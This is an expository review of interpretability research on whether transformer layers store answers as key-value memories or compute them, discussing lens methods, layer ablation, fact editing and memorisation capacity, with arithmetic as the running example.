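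The logit lens often fails. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens, so its average output differed from the model's final output by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits. One reason for the failures is that a network can encode the same information in different directions at different depths, while the unembedding matrix fits only the directions used at the final layer.

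Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for this by training a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\tilde{p}^{\,l} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U (A_l x^l + b_l)\big).$$

This lens is trained to match the model's own final output, not the correct answer. Its predictions on general text tended to converge smoothly to that output, and each successive layer predicted the text better. This partly supplies the control missing from Zhang's work, because most of the text is not arithmetic.

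In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) chose the logit lens because it shows whether the answer is already readable from a layer's vector. The tuned lens instead shows what that vector is likely to become after further processing. Neither lens is well suited to finding a carry, which need not resemble any output token.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models, including LLaMA-2-7B, on Wikipedia text. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75 percent of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. Nearly 80 percent of those early predictions changed by the end. The paper calls this pattern "guess-then-refine", though "refine" seems too mild a word when most of the guesses are replaced. The lens may also be partly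 responsible for these guesses, because when a vector carries little information about the next token, a lens trained to match the final output does best by assigning high probability to common tokens.

A patching experiment by Gupta and colleagues avoids that problem. They took the vector at the answer position from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted it, at the same layer, into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a late one. So the network seems to determine which answers are possible and then pick one in two distinct stages, rather than evenly improving a single estimate.

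### Removing and swapping layers

If one block computes a carry and the next block uses it, swapping the two should make the sum wrong. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single blocks and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, using a million tokens of general text. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy. Changes to the first block were catastrophic, but deleting or swapping middle blocks did little harm, and swapping did less than deleting. So on most text, neighbouring middle blocks don't seem to depend on running in a strict order.

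Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages. The network first combines tokens into words and names, then builds up features of the text, then turns these into candidate predictions, and finally suppresses what doesn't fit. During the second stage, the logit lens shows little progress towards the final output, although earlier studies had found that probes could extract increasing amounts of information at these depths. If each layer improved a single running estimate, the logit lens would show more progress at this stage. These results are averages over many kinds of token, as Lad and colleagues point out, so they could hide a procedure that runs only on arithmetic problems.

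There is some sign of that. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) note in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that earlier studies all found models robust to removing or swapping layers, except on mathematics. In one of those studies, removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but a larger effect on mathematical problems.

Csordás and colleagues therefore concentrated on mathematics, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and ten grade-school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They skipped one block at a time and measured how much the outputs of later blocks changed. Those outputs changed a lot when the skipped block was in the first half of the network and much less when it was in the second half, although second-half blocks mattered just as much for the prediction itself. Second-half blocks also had almost no effect on later tokens,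 except for a few at the very top. The logit lens predictions started to approach the final output at about the midpoint too.

This is much better evidence for refinement than Zhang's curve because it comes from interventions, although the sample is equally small. It applies only to the second half of the network. In the first half, Csordás and colleagues found blocks that may well build on one another's output, so those blocks could be carrying out a procedure.

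Deleting layers can also make them seem more important than they are. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) found that, in a model that reuses its blocks in a loop, stopping after one step instead of eight raised the loss by 1.43 nats. Nearly half of that increase came from disturbing the vector's statistics and the final readout, not from losing the computation in the missing steps. The result comes from a single undertrained model, but the same problem could affect any experiment that cuts a network short.

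### Refinement or averaging

Even if layers don't combine sub-results, they may not be refining an estimate as iterative inference describes. Liu and colleagues distinguish two alternatives to composition. The blocks might follow a smooth path towards the output, each taking a small step in roughly the same direction as the last. Or many blocks might approximate the same transformation with different errors, which average out when their outputs are summed.

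In Pythia-410m, 99.6 percent of tokens received similar small updates throughout the middle layers. Most of the exceptions that Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of documents. Deeper Pythia models made proportionally smaller updates instead of adding new kinds of step. Neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, which is evidence against a smooth path.

The two alternatives also predict that loss falls with depth at different rates. If $\ell$ blocks act as a committee whose contributions are averaged, each contributes an error of order $1/\ell$. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error is of order $\sqrt{\ell}\cdot 1/\ell = 1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the error, so the avoidable loss shrinks as $1/\ell$. If the blocks instead follow a smooth path, a similar argument gives $1/\ell^3$ once training has converged. Small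 test networks behaved as predicted in both cases. Liu and colleagues also fitted about 200 data points from Chinchilla, a study of how loss depends on model size, and found an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which favours averaging.

Layers that average their estimates could still compute an answer, and this analysis can't show what any one layer does. Liu and colleagues accept that layers may form groups that do different jobs, with averaging inside each group. In arithmetic, for example, one group could work out the carries and the next the digits, and the loss would depend on depth in the same way.

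### Do harder problems use more layers?

A network that composes sub-results should need more layers for problems with more steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by how strongly each layer affects later computation. The score stayed flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across questions that require different numbers of linked facts, with 20 examples at each level. They also trained linear maps from the vectors of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to those of a 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers.

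In another test, Csordás and colleagues replaced the vector at one position with an uninformative average and checked how deep in the network this still changed the answer. For an arithmetic question in Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle layers. Numbers needed for later steps did not matter at greater depths than the others, which they take as a sign that no composition happens. That inference looks too strong because, as with Yan's patching results, the network could collect all its inputs by the middle and calculate afterwards.

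*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extended the comparison to Qwen models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to write out long reasoning, and again found that they under-used their depth regardless of size, training or task. However, estimates of effective depth can vary widely with the measure used. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026), a measure based on changes in the residual stream put the effective depth of MiniMax-M2 at 26 to 47 percent of its layers, while one based on the logit lens gave 89 to 94 percent on the same tasks.

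Curth and colleagues used a cleaner test, with prompts that are chains of family relations. In one story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to complete a last sentence with what Elizabeth is to Michael. The answer is always one token. The chains have two to ten links, with 100 stories for each length. In most small models, predictions began to improve at the same layer for every length. In several larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B, they began to improve several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Patching showed that models generally used more layers to bring information together when the chain was longer. This is limited evidence for composition, and it partly contradicts the flat depth scores.

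Their results also include a case in which the final layers moved away from the right answer, a change that Zhang's measure would count as progress. On ten-link stories, the logit lens recovered the correct relation from the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning up to 50 percent of the time, but the final output was correct only 10 percent of the time. The model often ended by predicting a blank line to fill in, perhaps because it was later trained on a different format.

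In pretrained models, the evidence for refinement is fairly good in the later layers and weak in the earlier ones. Training seems to matter more than architecture. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical problems, all of them used more layers for later steps. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly failed to produce this effect. But Curth and colleagues got a clear effect from fine-tuning GPT-2 and Pythia on the family stories, and it was strongest when they let the models lose their general language ability.

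## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Gradual convergence doesn't show that a network's corrections come from memory. Research that Zhang doesn't cite might support that claim better. It treats feed-forward layers as key-value memories, in which each neuron has a pattern it responds to (its key) and a vector it adds when that pattern is present (its value). This describes the layer correctly, but it's much less clear that it implies the layer stores answers.

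### From attention to memory

The key-value account starts from the layer's sum over neurons, $\sum_u m_u\, v_u + b_2$, where $m_u = \text{ReLU}(k_u \cdot x + b_{1,u})$ is the activation of neuron $u$. The dot product $k_u \cdot x$ is large when the input vector points in a similar direction to the key, so $m_u$ measures how well the input matches the key. If the match is poor, the activation is zero and the neuron adds nothing to the sum.

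Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, pointed out how close this is to attention. If we drop the biases and replace ReLU with a softmax over all the neurons, the layer computes

$$\sum_u a_u\, v_u, \qquad a_u = \frac{e^{k_u \cdot x}}{\sum_w e^{k_w \cdot x}} .$$

A feed-forward layer is an attention head whose keys and values are weights, so they stay the same for every input. An ordinary head computes its keys and values from the text.

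Sukhbaatar and colleagues then removed the feed-forward layers and gave the attention heads extra learned keys and values. Their 114-million-parameter model predicted characters of Wikipedia text as well as their earlier 209-million-parameter transformer (both 0.98 bits per character). A model of this type performed poorly without the extra keys and values. An ordinary transformer with softmax in place of ReLU also did worse than the merged design, so the two kinds of layer are not fully interchangeable in practice.

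Geva and colleagues kept the ordinary layer and compared it with an older design called a neural memory, which uses the softmax formula above. The only real difference is the softmax, which makes neurons share a fixed total weight, whereas any number of neurons in a ReLU layer can be strongly active at once. Geva and colleagues noted that the replacement experiment gives little evidence about what ordinary feed-forward layers do. They conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the preceding text and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next.

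### An adder written as a memory

This derivation holds whatever the network has learned. Any network with one hidden layer computes a sum of activations times output weights, so we can write it as a key-value memory, even if its weights are random or it calculates its answers.

The carry neurons from the column-addition example show this. Suppose the residual stream contains the column sum $s$ along a direction $\hat{s}$, and the layer should write the carry along $\hat{c}$ and the digit along $\hat{d}$. Three neurons are enough:

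| Key | Bias | Active when the column sum is | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat{s}$ | 0 | 1 or more | $\hat{d}$ |
| $\hat{s}$ | −9 | 10 or more | $\hat{c} - 10\,\hat{d}$ |
| $\hat{s}$ | −10 | 11 or more | $-\hat{c} + 10\,\hat{d}$ |

For 7 + 5, the sum is 12 and the activations are 12, 3 and 2. The carry is 3 − 2 = 1, and the digit is 12 − 30 + 20 = 2. These three "memories" handle all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, and none of them is an entry for 7 + 5.

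A real lookup table is also a sum of activations times values. Suppose the stream has a separate direction for each possible digit in each row. A neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{top is 7} + \text{bottom is 5} - 1)$ is active only for 7 + 5, and its value can be $\hat{c} + 2\,\hat{d}$. A hundred neurons like this would cover every pair of digits, ignoring incoming carries. Both layers give the same answers.

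The key-value description also fits gated layers. A SwiGLU neuron has two input vectors instead of one, and its activation, the product of the two responses, can be negative, but the layer still sums activations times values. Under this description, the pair of gated neurons that multiplies any two numbers exactly would count as two memories.

Conversely, we can describe a calculation as a table, as *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts by a Google DeepMind team about how a language model recalls facts, points out. For any finite set of inputs, we can list a neuron's activation on each one, for example 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. That list describes the neuron exactly, and the network's output is a sum of such lists. This works just as well for a network that generalises to new inputs, but such a network may also have a shorter description, such as "active when the column sum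 is at least 10".

Some researchers use the word "memory" for layers that plainly calculate. Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026), in *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, trained a network on an artificial task and found separate groups of neurons for taking a sum and for taking a maximum. Ablating either group impaired its own operation but not the other, a double dissociation. They call the layer both a key-value memory and a "dynamic computational engine", and the algebra makes the two descriptions compatible.

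### What the keys respond to

Since every feed-forward layer has this form, any evidence that a layer acts as a memory has to come from what its particular keys and values contain. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They chose 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 in total. For each neuron, they computed the activation after every word of every training sentence and kept the 25 sentence beginnings with the highest activations. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25.

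The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6. These patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the sentence beginnings. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", one in layer 13 to text ending partway through a range of times, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Up to layer 9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word, while from layer 10 on, more of them concerned meaning. In a further test on 1,600 neurons, removing the last word of the text reduced activations less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

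To test the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the token it raised most was the one that came next in the neuron's top example. Agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then rose to 3.5 percent. A random token from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004 percent of the time. That baseline is too easy to beat, because a value that favoured "the", which makes up around 5 percent of English text, would do about as well as the upper layers. The low agreement in the early layers isn't strong evidence against memory either, because reading early layers with the unembedding matrix has the same problem here as in the logit lens.

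Individual neurons provide more convincing evidence. Geva and colleagues took the 100 values that gave the highest probability to a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of these values, at least one of the neuron's top 50 examples continued with that token. One value's top token was "part", and 92 percent of its neuron's top examples continued with that word, as in "owing in large part". This looks like a stored pattern with a stored continuation. But many of the matches were much weaker. For one value whose top token was "jail", only 4 percent of the examples continued with that word.

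A single one of these neurons rarely determines a layer's output. On 4,000 pieces of text outside the training data, between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 neurons were typically active. In every layer, the token that the summed output raised most was not the top token of any single value in at least about 68 percent of cases. When it was the top token of at least one value, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60 percent of cases, and the text was shorter than five tokens in 43 percent. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very common continuations, while most predictions have to be composed from many neurons.

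This rules out a simple table with one neuron per answer, but it doesn't show whether the layer stores answers or computes them. In the three-neuron adder, too, no single value vector contains the digit 2 for 7 + 5, which appears only when the layer adds all three contributions.

Looking at top examples can also make a neuron that calculates look like a memory. The adder's neuron with bias −9 is active for half of all digit combinations, but its activation is highest when the column sum is 19. The top 25 examples in a large set of sums would therefore all be 9 + 9 with an incoming carry. An annotator would reasonably label the neuron "9 + 9 with a carry" and have no reason to suspect it also helps with 7 + 5. The same problem applies to Geva and colleagues' neurons. If at least a tenth of a layer's neurons are active on typical text, the average neuron in that layer is active at millions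 of places in the training text, but the annotators saw only 25 of those places for each neuron.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Many researchers have stopped looking at single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to separate these features. It takes a vector $x$ from the language model and learns to reproduce it as

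$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

usually with many more hidden units than $x$ has dimensions. Its training penalises it for having many units active at once, so that each unit will ideally stand for one recognisable thing.

This formula has the same form as the feed-forward formula, so each unit of an autoencoder also has a key and a value. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) asked whether an autoencoder's features are more readable than the layer's own neurons. In one test, a language model summarised in words when a feature was active, then used the summary to predict whether the feature would be active on new text. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the autoencoder scored 0.78 and the ordinary neurons 0.71. Keeping only the ten most active neurons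 at each position raised the neurons' score to 0.77.

However, a version of the model with random weights scored 0.68. It had learned nothing, so much of the score must come from something other than learned patterns. In Llama-3.1-8B the gap was larger, with 0.75 for the neurons and 0.66 for random weights. A test of recognisable patterns therefore needs an untrained network as a control, which Geva and colleagues' annotation study didn't have.

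In Ye and colleagues' study, one author also inspected 50 randomly chosen features of each kind, without knowing which kind was which. The author found no clear pattern in 36 of the 50 neurons and 35 of the 50 autoencoder features, so the two kinds were about equally interpretable, but neither was very interpretable. Geva and colleagues, by contrast, found at least one pattern for every neuron. Part of the gap is probably because their annotators needed to see a pattern in only 3 of 25 examples. The two studies also used different models.

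A related tool, the transcoder, learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input using sparse features. Ye and colleagues compared the transcoder's value vectors with the layer's. Only 5.7 percent of the layer's 9,216 neurons had a near-identical counterpart in the transcoder, and 66 percent of the transcoder's 16,384 features had no similar counterpart in the layer. Ye and colleagues can't tell whether the transcoder separated mixed features correctly or introduced features that the layer doesn't use. Either way, a readable transcoder feature isn't necessarily an entry in the original layer's memory.

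### Finding and editing facts

The memory account is strongest for facts about the world. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers barely helps you work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for, so a model that reliably gives the right team for both must have stored both facts somewhere in its weights. Where and how it stores them are the open questions.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai and colleagues built on Geva and colleagues' account to look for such facts. Their prompts had a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", for which the stored fact would be (Ireland, capital, Dublin). According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), they studied BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, and scored each feed-forward neuron using integrated gradients, which raises the neuron's activation from zero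 to its normal level in small steps and adds up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly across many differently worded prompts for the same fact. Turning these "knowledge neurons" up strengthened the model's expression of the fact, and turning them down weakened it.

The score measures how much a neuron contributes to the answer, whatever the reason. On the sum 7 + 5, the same method would pick out the adder's carry neurons. Calling the selected neurons part of a memory makes sense for Dublin, because we already know that the model must have stored something. Doing the same for arithmetic would assume that the model stores the answer, when the question is whether it stores or computes it.

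Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to rewrite individual facts. They first used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "the Eiffel Tower", so that the model lost the answer, and then restored internal values one place at a time to see which ones brought it back. This pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject. Their editing method, ROME, changes the output matrix $W_2$ of one such layer. If $m$ is the vector of neuron activations for the Eiffel Tower and $o$ is an output that will make the model place it in Rome, a simplified version of the edit is

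$$W_2' = W_2 + \frac{(o - W_2 m)\,m^{\top}}{m \cdot m} .$$

Multiplying $W_2'$ by $m$ gives exactly $o$. For another input with activations $m'$, the output changes in proportion to $m \cdot m'$, so the edit barely affects inputs that activate quite different neurons. The full method also uses statistics of the activations on other text to limit side effects.

The edit can work even if the original matrix had no separate entry for the fact, because the algebra holds for any matrix and any nonzero $m$. The same edit could overwrite an adder's answer to one sum, though it would also disturb other sums with overlapping activations. Editing shows that a feed-forward layer can hold a new association, but it's weak evidence about how the layer produced the old answer.

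In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether finding where a network stores a fact helps in choosing where to edit it. They note that many researchers had checked their conclusions about storage by editing the place they identified and seeing the behaviour change. This doesn't show that the edit had to be made there or works better there than elsewhere. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a set of notes from a ROME co-author's research group, summarises the result as showing that edits can change a fact at a different location from the one causal tracing identifies. One possible reason is that an edit elsewhere adds a stronger signal for the new answer and leaves the old fact in place.

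In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu and colleagues object to the word "knowledge". They found that the same editing methods can change how a model handles grammar, such as whether it uses a singular or plural form. This agreement between words is a regularity that applies to countless sentences, including new ones. If the methods work on both facts and regularities, their success doesn't show whether a neuron holds a single fact or part of a rule.

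### How a layer can store more facts than it has neurons

Even where a network must have memorised something, there need not be one key per fact. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give a mathematical account of how a network can spread facts over all its weights. The simplest case is a single matrix. Give each subject $x$ a random unit vector $e_x$ and each answer $y$ a random unit vector $u_y$, both with $d$ dimensions. To store the correct answer $f(x)$ for each of $N$ subjects, add up one matrix per fact:

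$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^{\top} .$$

When the input is $e_x$, the score of answer $y$ is

$$u_y^{\top} W e_x = \sum_{x'} (u_y \cdot u_{f(x')})\,(e_{x'} \cdot e_x) .$$

For the correct answer, the term with $x' = x$ is exactly 1. If no two subjects share an answer, each of the other terms is a product of two dot products between unrelated random vectors. Each dot product is typically around $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, so each term is around $1/d$ with a random sign, and their sum is about $\sqrt{N}/d$. The correct answer therefore stands out as long as $N$ is well below $d^2$, the number of weights in the matrix.

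Nichani and colleagues prove a similar result for feed-forward layers. Up to logarithmic factors, a layer with $m$ neurons can store about $md$ facts, far more than one per neuron. In the basic version of their construction, the keys are random vectors, and each value combines the answers to all the facts:

$$v_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_x h(k_i \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x)},$$

where $h$ is a fixed polynomial. (The version that reaches full capacity needs a more complicated construction.) An annotator would find no meaningful pattern in these keys, although the layer does nothing except recall memorised pairs. The adder is the opposite case, because its keys have a clear meaning and it has memorised no pairs. So recognisable keys are neither necessary nor sufficient for memorisation.

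They also prove that any perfect memory of $N$ inputs, each with an answer drawn at random from $M$ options, needs at least $N \log_2 M$ bits. For the 8,100 products of two-digit numbers, with 10,000 possible answers, this would be about 108,000 bits, or 13 kilobytes, if the answers were random. Products are not random, so a network can get them right with far less storage by using their regularities.

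Attention can store facts as well. Nichani and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer without any feed-forward layer can answer every question in an artificial fact-recall task. For the capital of France, one head attends to "France" and raises the score of every answer associated with France, while another attends to "capital" and raises the score of every capital city. Paris is the only answer that both heads raise, so it scores highest. In their experiments with trained one-layer models, the number of stored facts grew in proportion to the total number of weights, and the models could use attention weights in place of feed-forward weights. This contradicts Zhang's theorem, which states that only feed-forward layers map questions to results.

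Large language models appear to do something similar. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the correct answer. In the earlier *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions and found that information from the relation ("is in the country of") reaches the final position before information from the subject. Fact recall in these models takes several steps, even though it depends on stored information.

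Nichani and colleagues also studied the order in which a simplified attention model learns facts when trained by gradient descent on a small artificial task. When there were many more subjects than relations, the model first learned which answers fit each relation, and only later learned the specific answer for each subject and relation. In the first stage, it would answer a question about the capital of France with a random capital.

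### An attempt to read the table

The team at Google DeepMind tried to find out how a real model stores a simple set of facts. They asked Pythia 2.8B whether each of 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football. They then ablated everything that wasn't needed for the task, which left five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons. These layers took in the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, and gave the right sport for 86 percent of a filtered set of names.

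The simplest explanation would be neurons that recognise a full name. A neuron computing $\text{ReLU}(\text{first name is Michael} + \text{surname is Jordan} - 1)$ could add everything the model knows about Michael Jordan. This is the same construction as the adder's lookup neuron for 7 + 5. The team tested several consequences of this idea, and the results went against it:

- If each neuron worked directly from the name, the five layers wouldn't need one another's output. Blocking the connections between them clearly reduced performance.
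- If the same neurons supplied everything about Michael Jordan, ablating one should affect many facts about Jordan. Across nine facts, there was almost no correlation in which neurons mattered, apart from two facts that were both years.
- If a neuron recognised the combination of names itself, its response to the combination should come from its own nonlinearity. For neurons that directly affected the predicted sport, typically only about 23 percent of this response did. Earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

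They then tried a second explanation, in which early layers scramble each name into a code unlike any other name's, and later layers look up the code. If the early layers only scrambled names, probes could not read the sport until the lookup, but the probes improved steadily from layer to layer. The team thinks a partial version of this explanation may be true but found it very hard to test.

One neuron was usually more active for baseball players than for the others. Ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to "goal" in "goalkeeping" and "External" in "External Links", so even this neuron probably wasn't an entry for baseball alone.

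The team concluded that it had mostly failed to explain how the layers work, and that this may be unavoidable. In what the team calls pure memorisation, earlier examples help with new ones only by showing which answers are common. The intermediate layers then have no useful general features to represent, so the best available explanation of the lookup may just be the full list of names and sports. This is plausible, but difficulty in reading a network isn't by itself evidence of memorisation, since researchers might also fail to recognise an unfamiliar calculation.

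### What Zhang's argument needs

People who call a feed-forward layer a memory may mean that its output is a sum of activations times values, that its neurons respond to recognisable patterns, or that it has memorised particular training inputs and their answers. The first is true of every feed-forward layer by algebra. Some neurons do respond to recognisable patterns, particularly in Geva and colleagues' examples, but neurons in a layer that computes its answers can do so too.

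Zhang's prediction that the network will fail on problems outside the training data depends on the network having memorised its training pairs. Research on fact recall shows that transformers can memorise arbitrary pairs and have plenty of capacity to do so. But most of these studies deliberately used facts that follow no rule, so they don't show that transformers also memorise when the answers follow a rule.

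Arithmetic isn't pure memorisation in the Google DeepMind team's sense, because examples seen in training can help with new ones. The final digits of two numbers determine the final digit of their product, and their sizes determine roughly how large it is. The team describes a middle category, "memorisation with rules of thumb", where general rules give most of the answers but there are exceptions. Their example is English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but a model has to memorise "children".

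Zhang's phrase "pattern storage" blurs these differences. It covers both a neuron that responds only to 23 × 17 and one that responds to any two numbers ending in 3 and 7, although only the first has stored an answer.

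## How to tell a stored answer from a computed one

### From lookup table to procedure

Storage and computation are the ends of a scale, and a network's place on it depends largely on how many inputs each stored item covers. A neuron that responds only to 23 × 17 helps with one of the 8,100 products of two-digit numbers, while a neuron that responds whenever the first number ends in 3 and the second in 7 helps with 81.

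A lookup table holds a separate answer for each input. A procedure is a fixed sequence of operations whose intermediate results produce the answer for any input in its range. Heuristics, which lie between these extremes, are partial rules that each cover many inputs and narrow down the answer without fully determining it. Nikankin and colleagues found such rules in Llama 3.

Several heuristics together can determine an answer that none of them could determine alone. In the earlier example of 23 × 17, the final digits show that the product ends in 1. The factors leave remainders of 5 and 8 when divided by 9, and since 5 × 8 = 40, the product must leave a remainder of 4. Only every 90th number meets both conditions (211, 301, 391, 481 and so on). Rounding both factors to the nearest ten gives an estimate of 400, and the closest candidate is 391.

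The same three rules fail on 34 × 34. The estimate is 30 × 30 = 900 and the closest candidate is 886, but the correct answer is 1,156. If the estimate were always less than 45 from the true product, the rules would give the correct answer for all 8,100 products.

A procedure can also use a table of stored answers. People who multiply 17 × 23 on paper usually know the products of single digits by heart, so they look up 3 × 7 = 21 but compute the final answer, 391. Whether a system stores or computes can therefore depend on which result we ask about.

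A table, a procedure and a set of heuristics can all give identical outputs on a finite set of inputs. If we run a procedure on all 8,100 pairs and write down the results, we get a table that matches the procedure on every pair. The three heuristics also match it if their estimate is good enough. No test based only on the answers to these 8,100 questions can distinguish them.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block made a similar point about conversation. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. After each remark from a person, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts the same way and outputs its next line. It could talk as well as an intelligent person while only searching a list. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had described a lookup table of this kind in 1956. Block concluded that whether behaviour is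 intelligent depends on the processing behind it, because two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and still process information differently.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the lack of intelligence in Block's machine shows in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes. That dispute is about what intelligence is, whereas whether a network stored or computed 391 is by definition a question about processing. Only Block's premise that the same behaviour can come from different processing matters here.

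Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if each word allowed only ten sensible continuations, there would be $10^{100}$ conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. A similar count can sometimes rule out a lookup table in a neural network.

### Counting the entries

To use this argument on a language model, we need to know how much it can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured this in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training small GPT-style transformers on random data. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently and at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to write down, so a sequence takes 704 bits. There was no rule to learn, so a model could predict a sequence better than chance only by memorising something about it.

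A model's probabilities also determine how far it can compress a sequence. A token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a more probable token takes fewer bits. Morris and colleagues counted the bits that each trained model saved by compressing its dataset. As they enlarged the dataset, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure varied with the model's shape, from about 2.9 to 3.9 at 16-bit precision. Training at 32-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits of precision didn't store data.

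In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies with random birthdays, universities and employers, and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. Reaching that capacity took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and after 100 exposures the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Models without feed-forward layers also came close to 2 bits after 1,000 exposures, which is further evidence against Zhang's claim that only those layers can hold the memorised mapping.

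Estimates vary with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that learned random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two better-known estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about $2.9 \times 10^{10}$ bits, and at 2 bits per parameter it can store $1.6 \times 10^{10}$. A plain table stores only the answers, one per question, because each answer's position identifies its question. Sums of two numbers below 1,000 have 1,999 possible values, so each answer takes about 11 bits, and a table covering all one million pairs takes about 11 million bits.

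| Table | Entries | Bits per entry | Total bits | Share of capacity at 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers below 1,000 | $10^6$ | 11 | $1.1 \times 10^7$ | 0.04% |
| Products of three-digit numbers | $8.1 \times 10^5$ | 20 | $1.6 \times 10^7$ | 0.06% |
| Products of four-digit numbers | $8.1 \times 10^7$ | 27 | $2.2 \times 10^9$ | 7.5% |
| Products of five-digit numbers | $8.1 \times 10^9$ | 33 | $2.7 \times 10^{11}$ | 930% |

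The table of sums fits easily, but the table of five-digit products doesn't. Morris and colleagues filled the models by gradient descent, so their figure is a lower bound on capacity. But 8 billion 16-bit weights can hold at most $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ bits, less than half of what the five-digit table needs. If a model of this size got all five-digit products right in one forward pass, it could not be reading them from a plain table.

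Storage capacity has to be counted in bits, because some theoretical results that count parameters require far more precision than real models have. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that a transformer can memorise the labels of $N$ input sequences with only about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. By that count, 90,000 parameters would be roughly enough for the $8.1 \times 10^9$ products of two five-digit numbers. But even if each label were only a yes or a no, $N$ random labels would contain $N$ bits, so each of the $\sqrt{N}$ parameters would have to hold about $\sqrt{N}$ bits. Here that means about 90,000 bits per parameter, while real models use 16 or 32.

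Training data sets a second limit, because a model can only memorise a table it has seen. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. If it needs 1,000 exposures per entry, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the million sums would take up about 6 billion tokens, or 0.04 percent of the training set. The five-digit products, at about ten tokens each, would need 81 trillion tokens, more than five times the whole training set.

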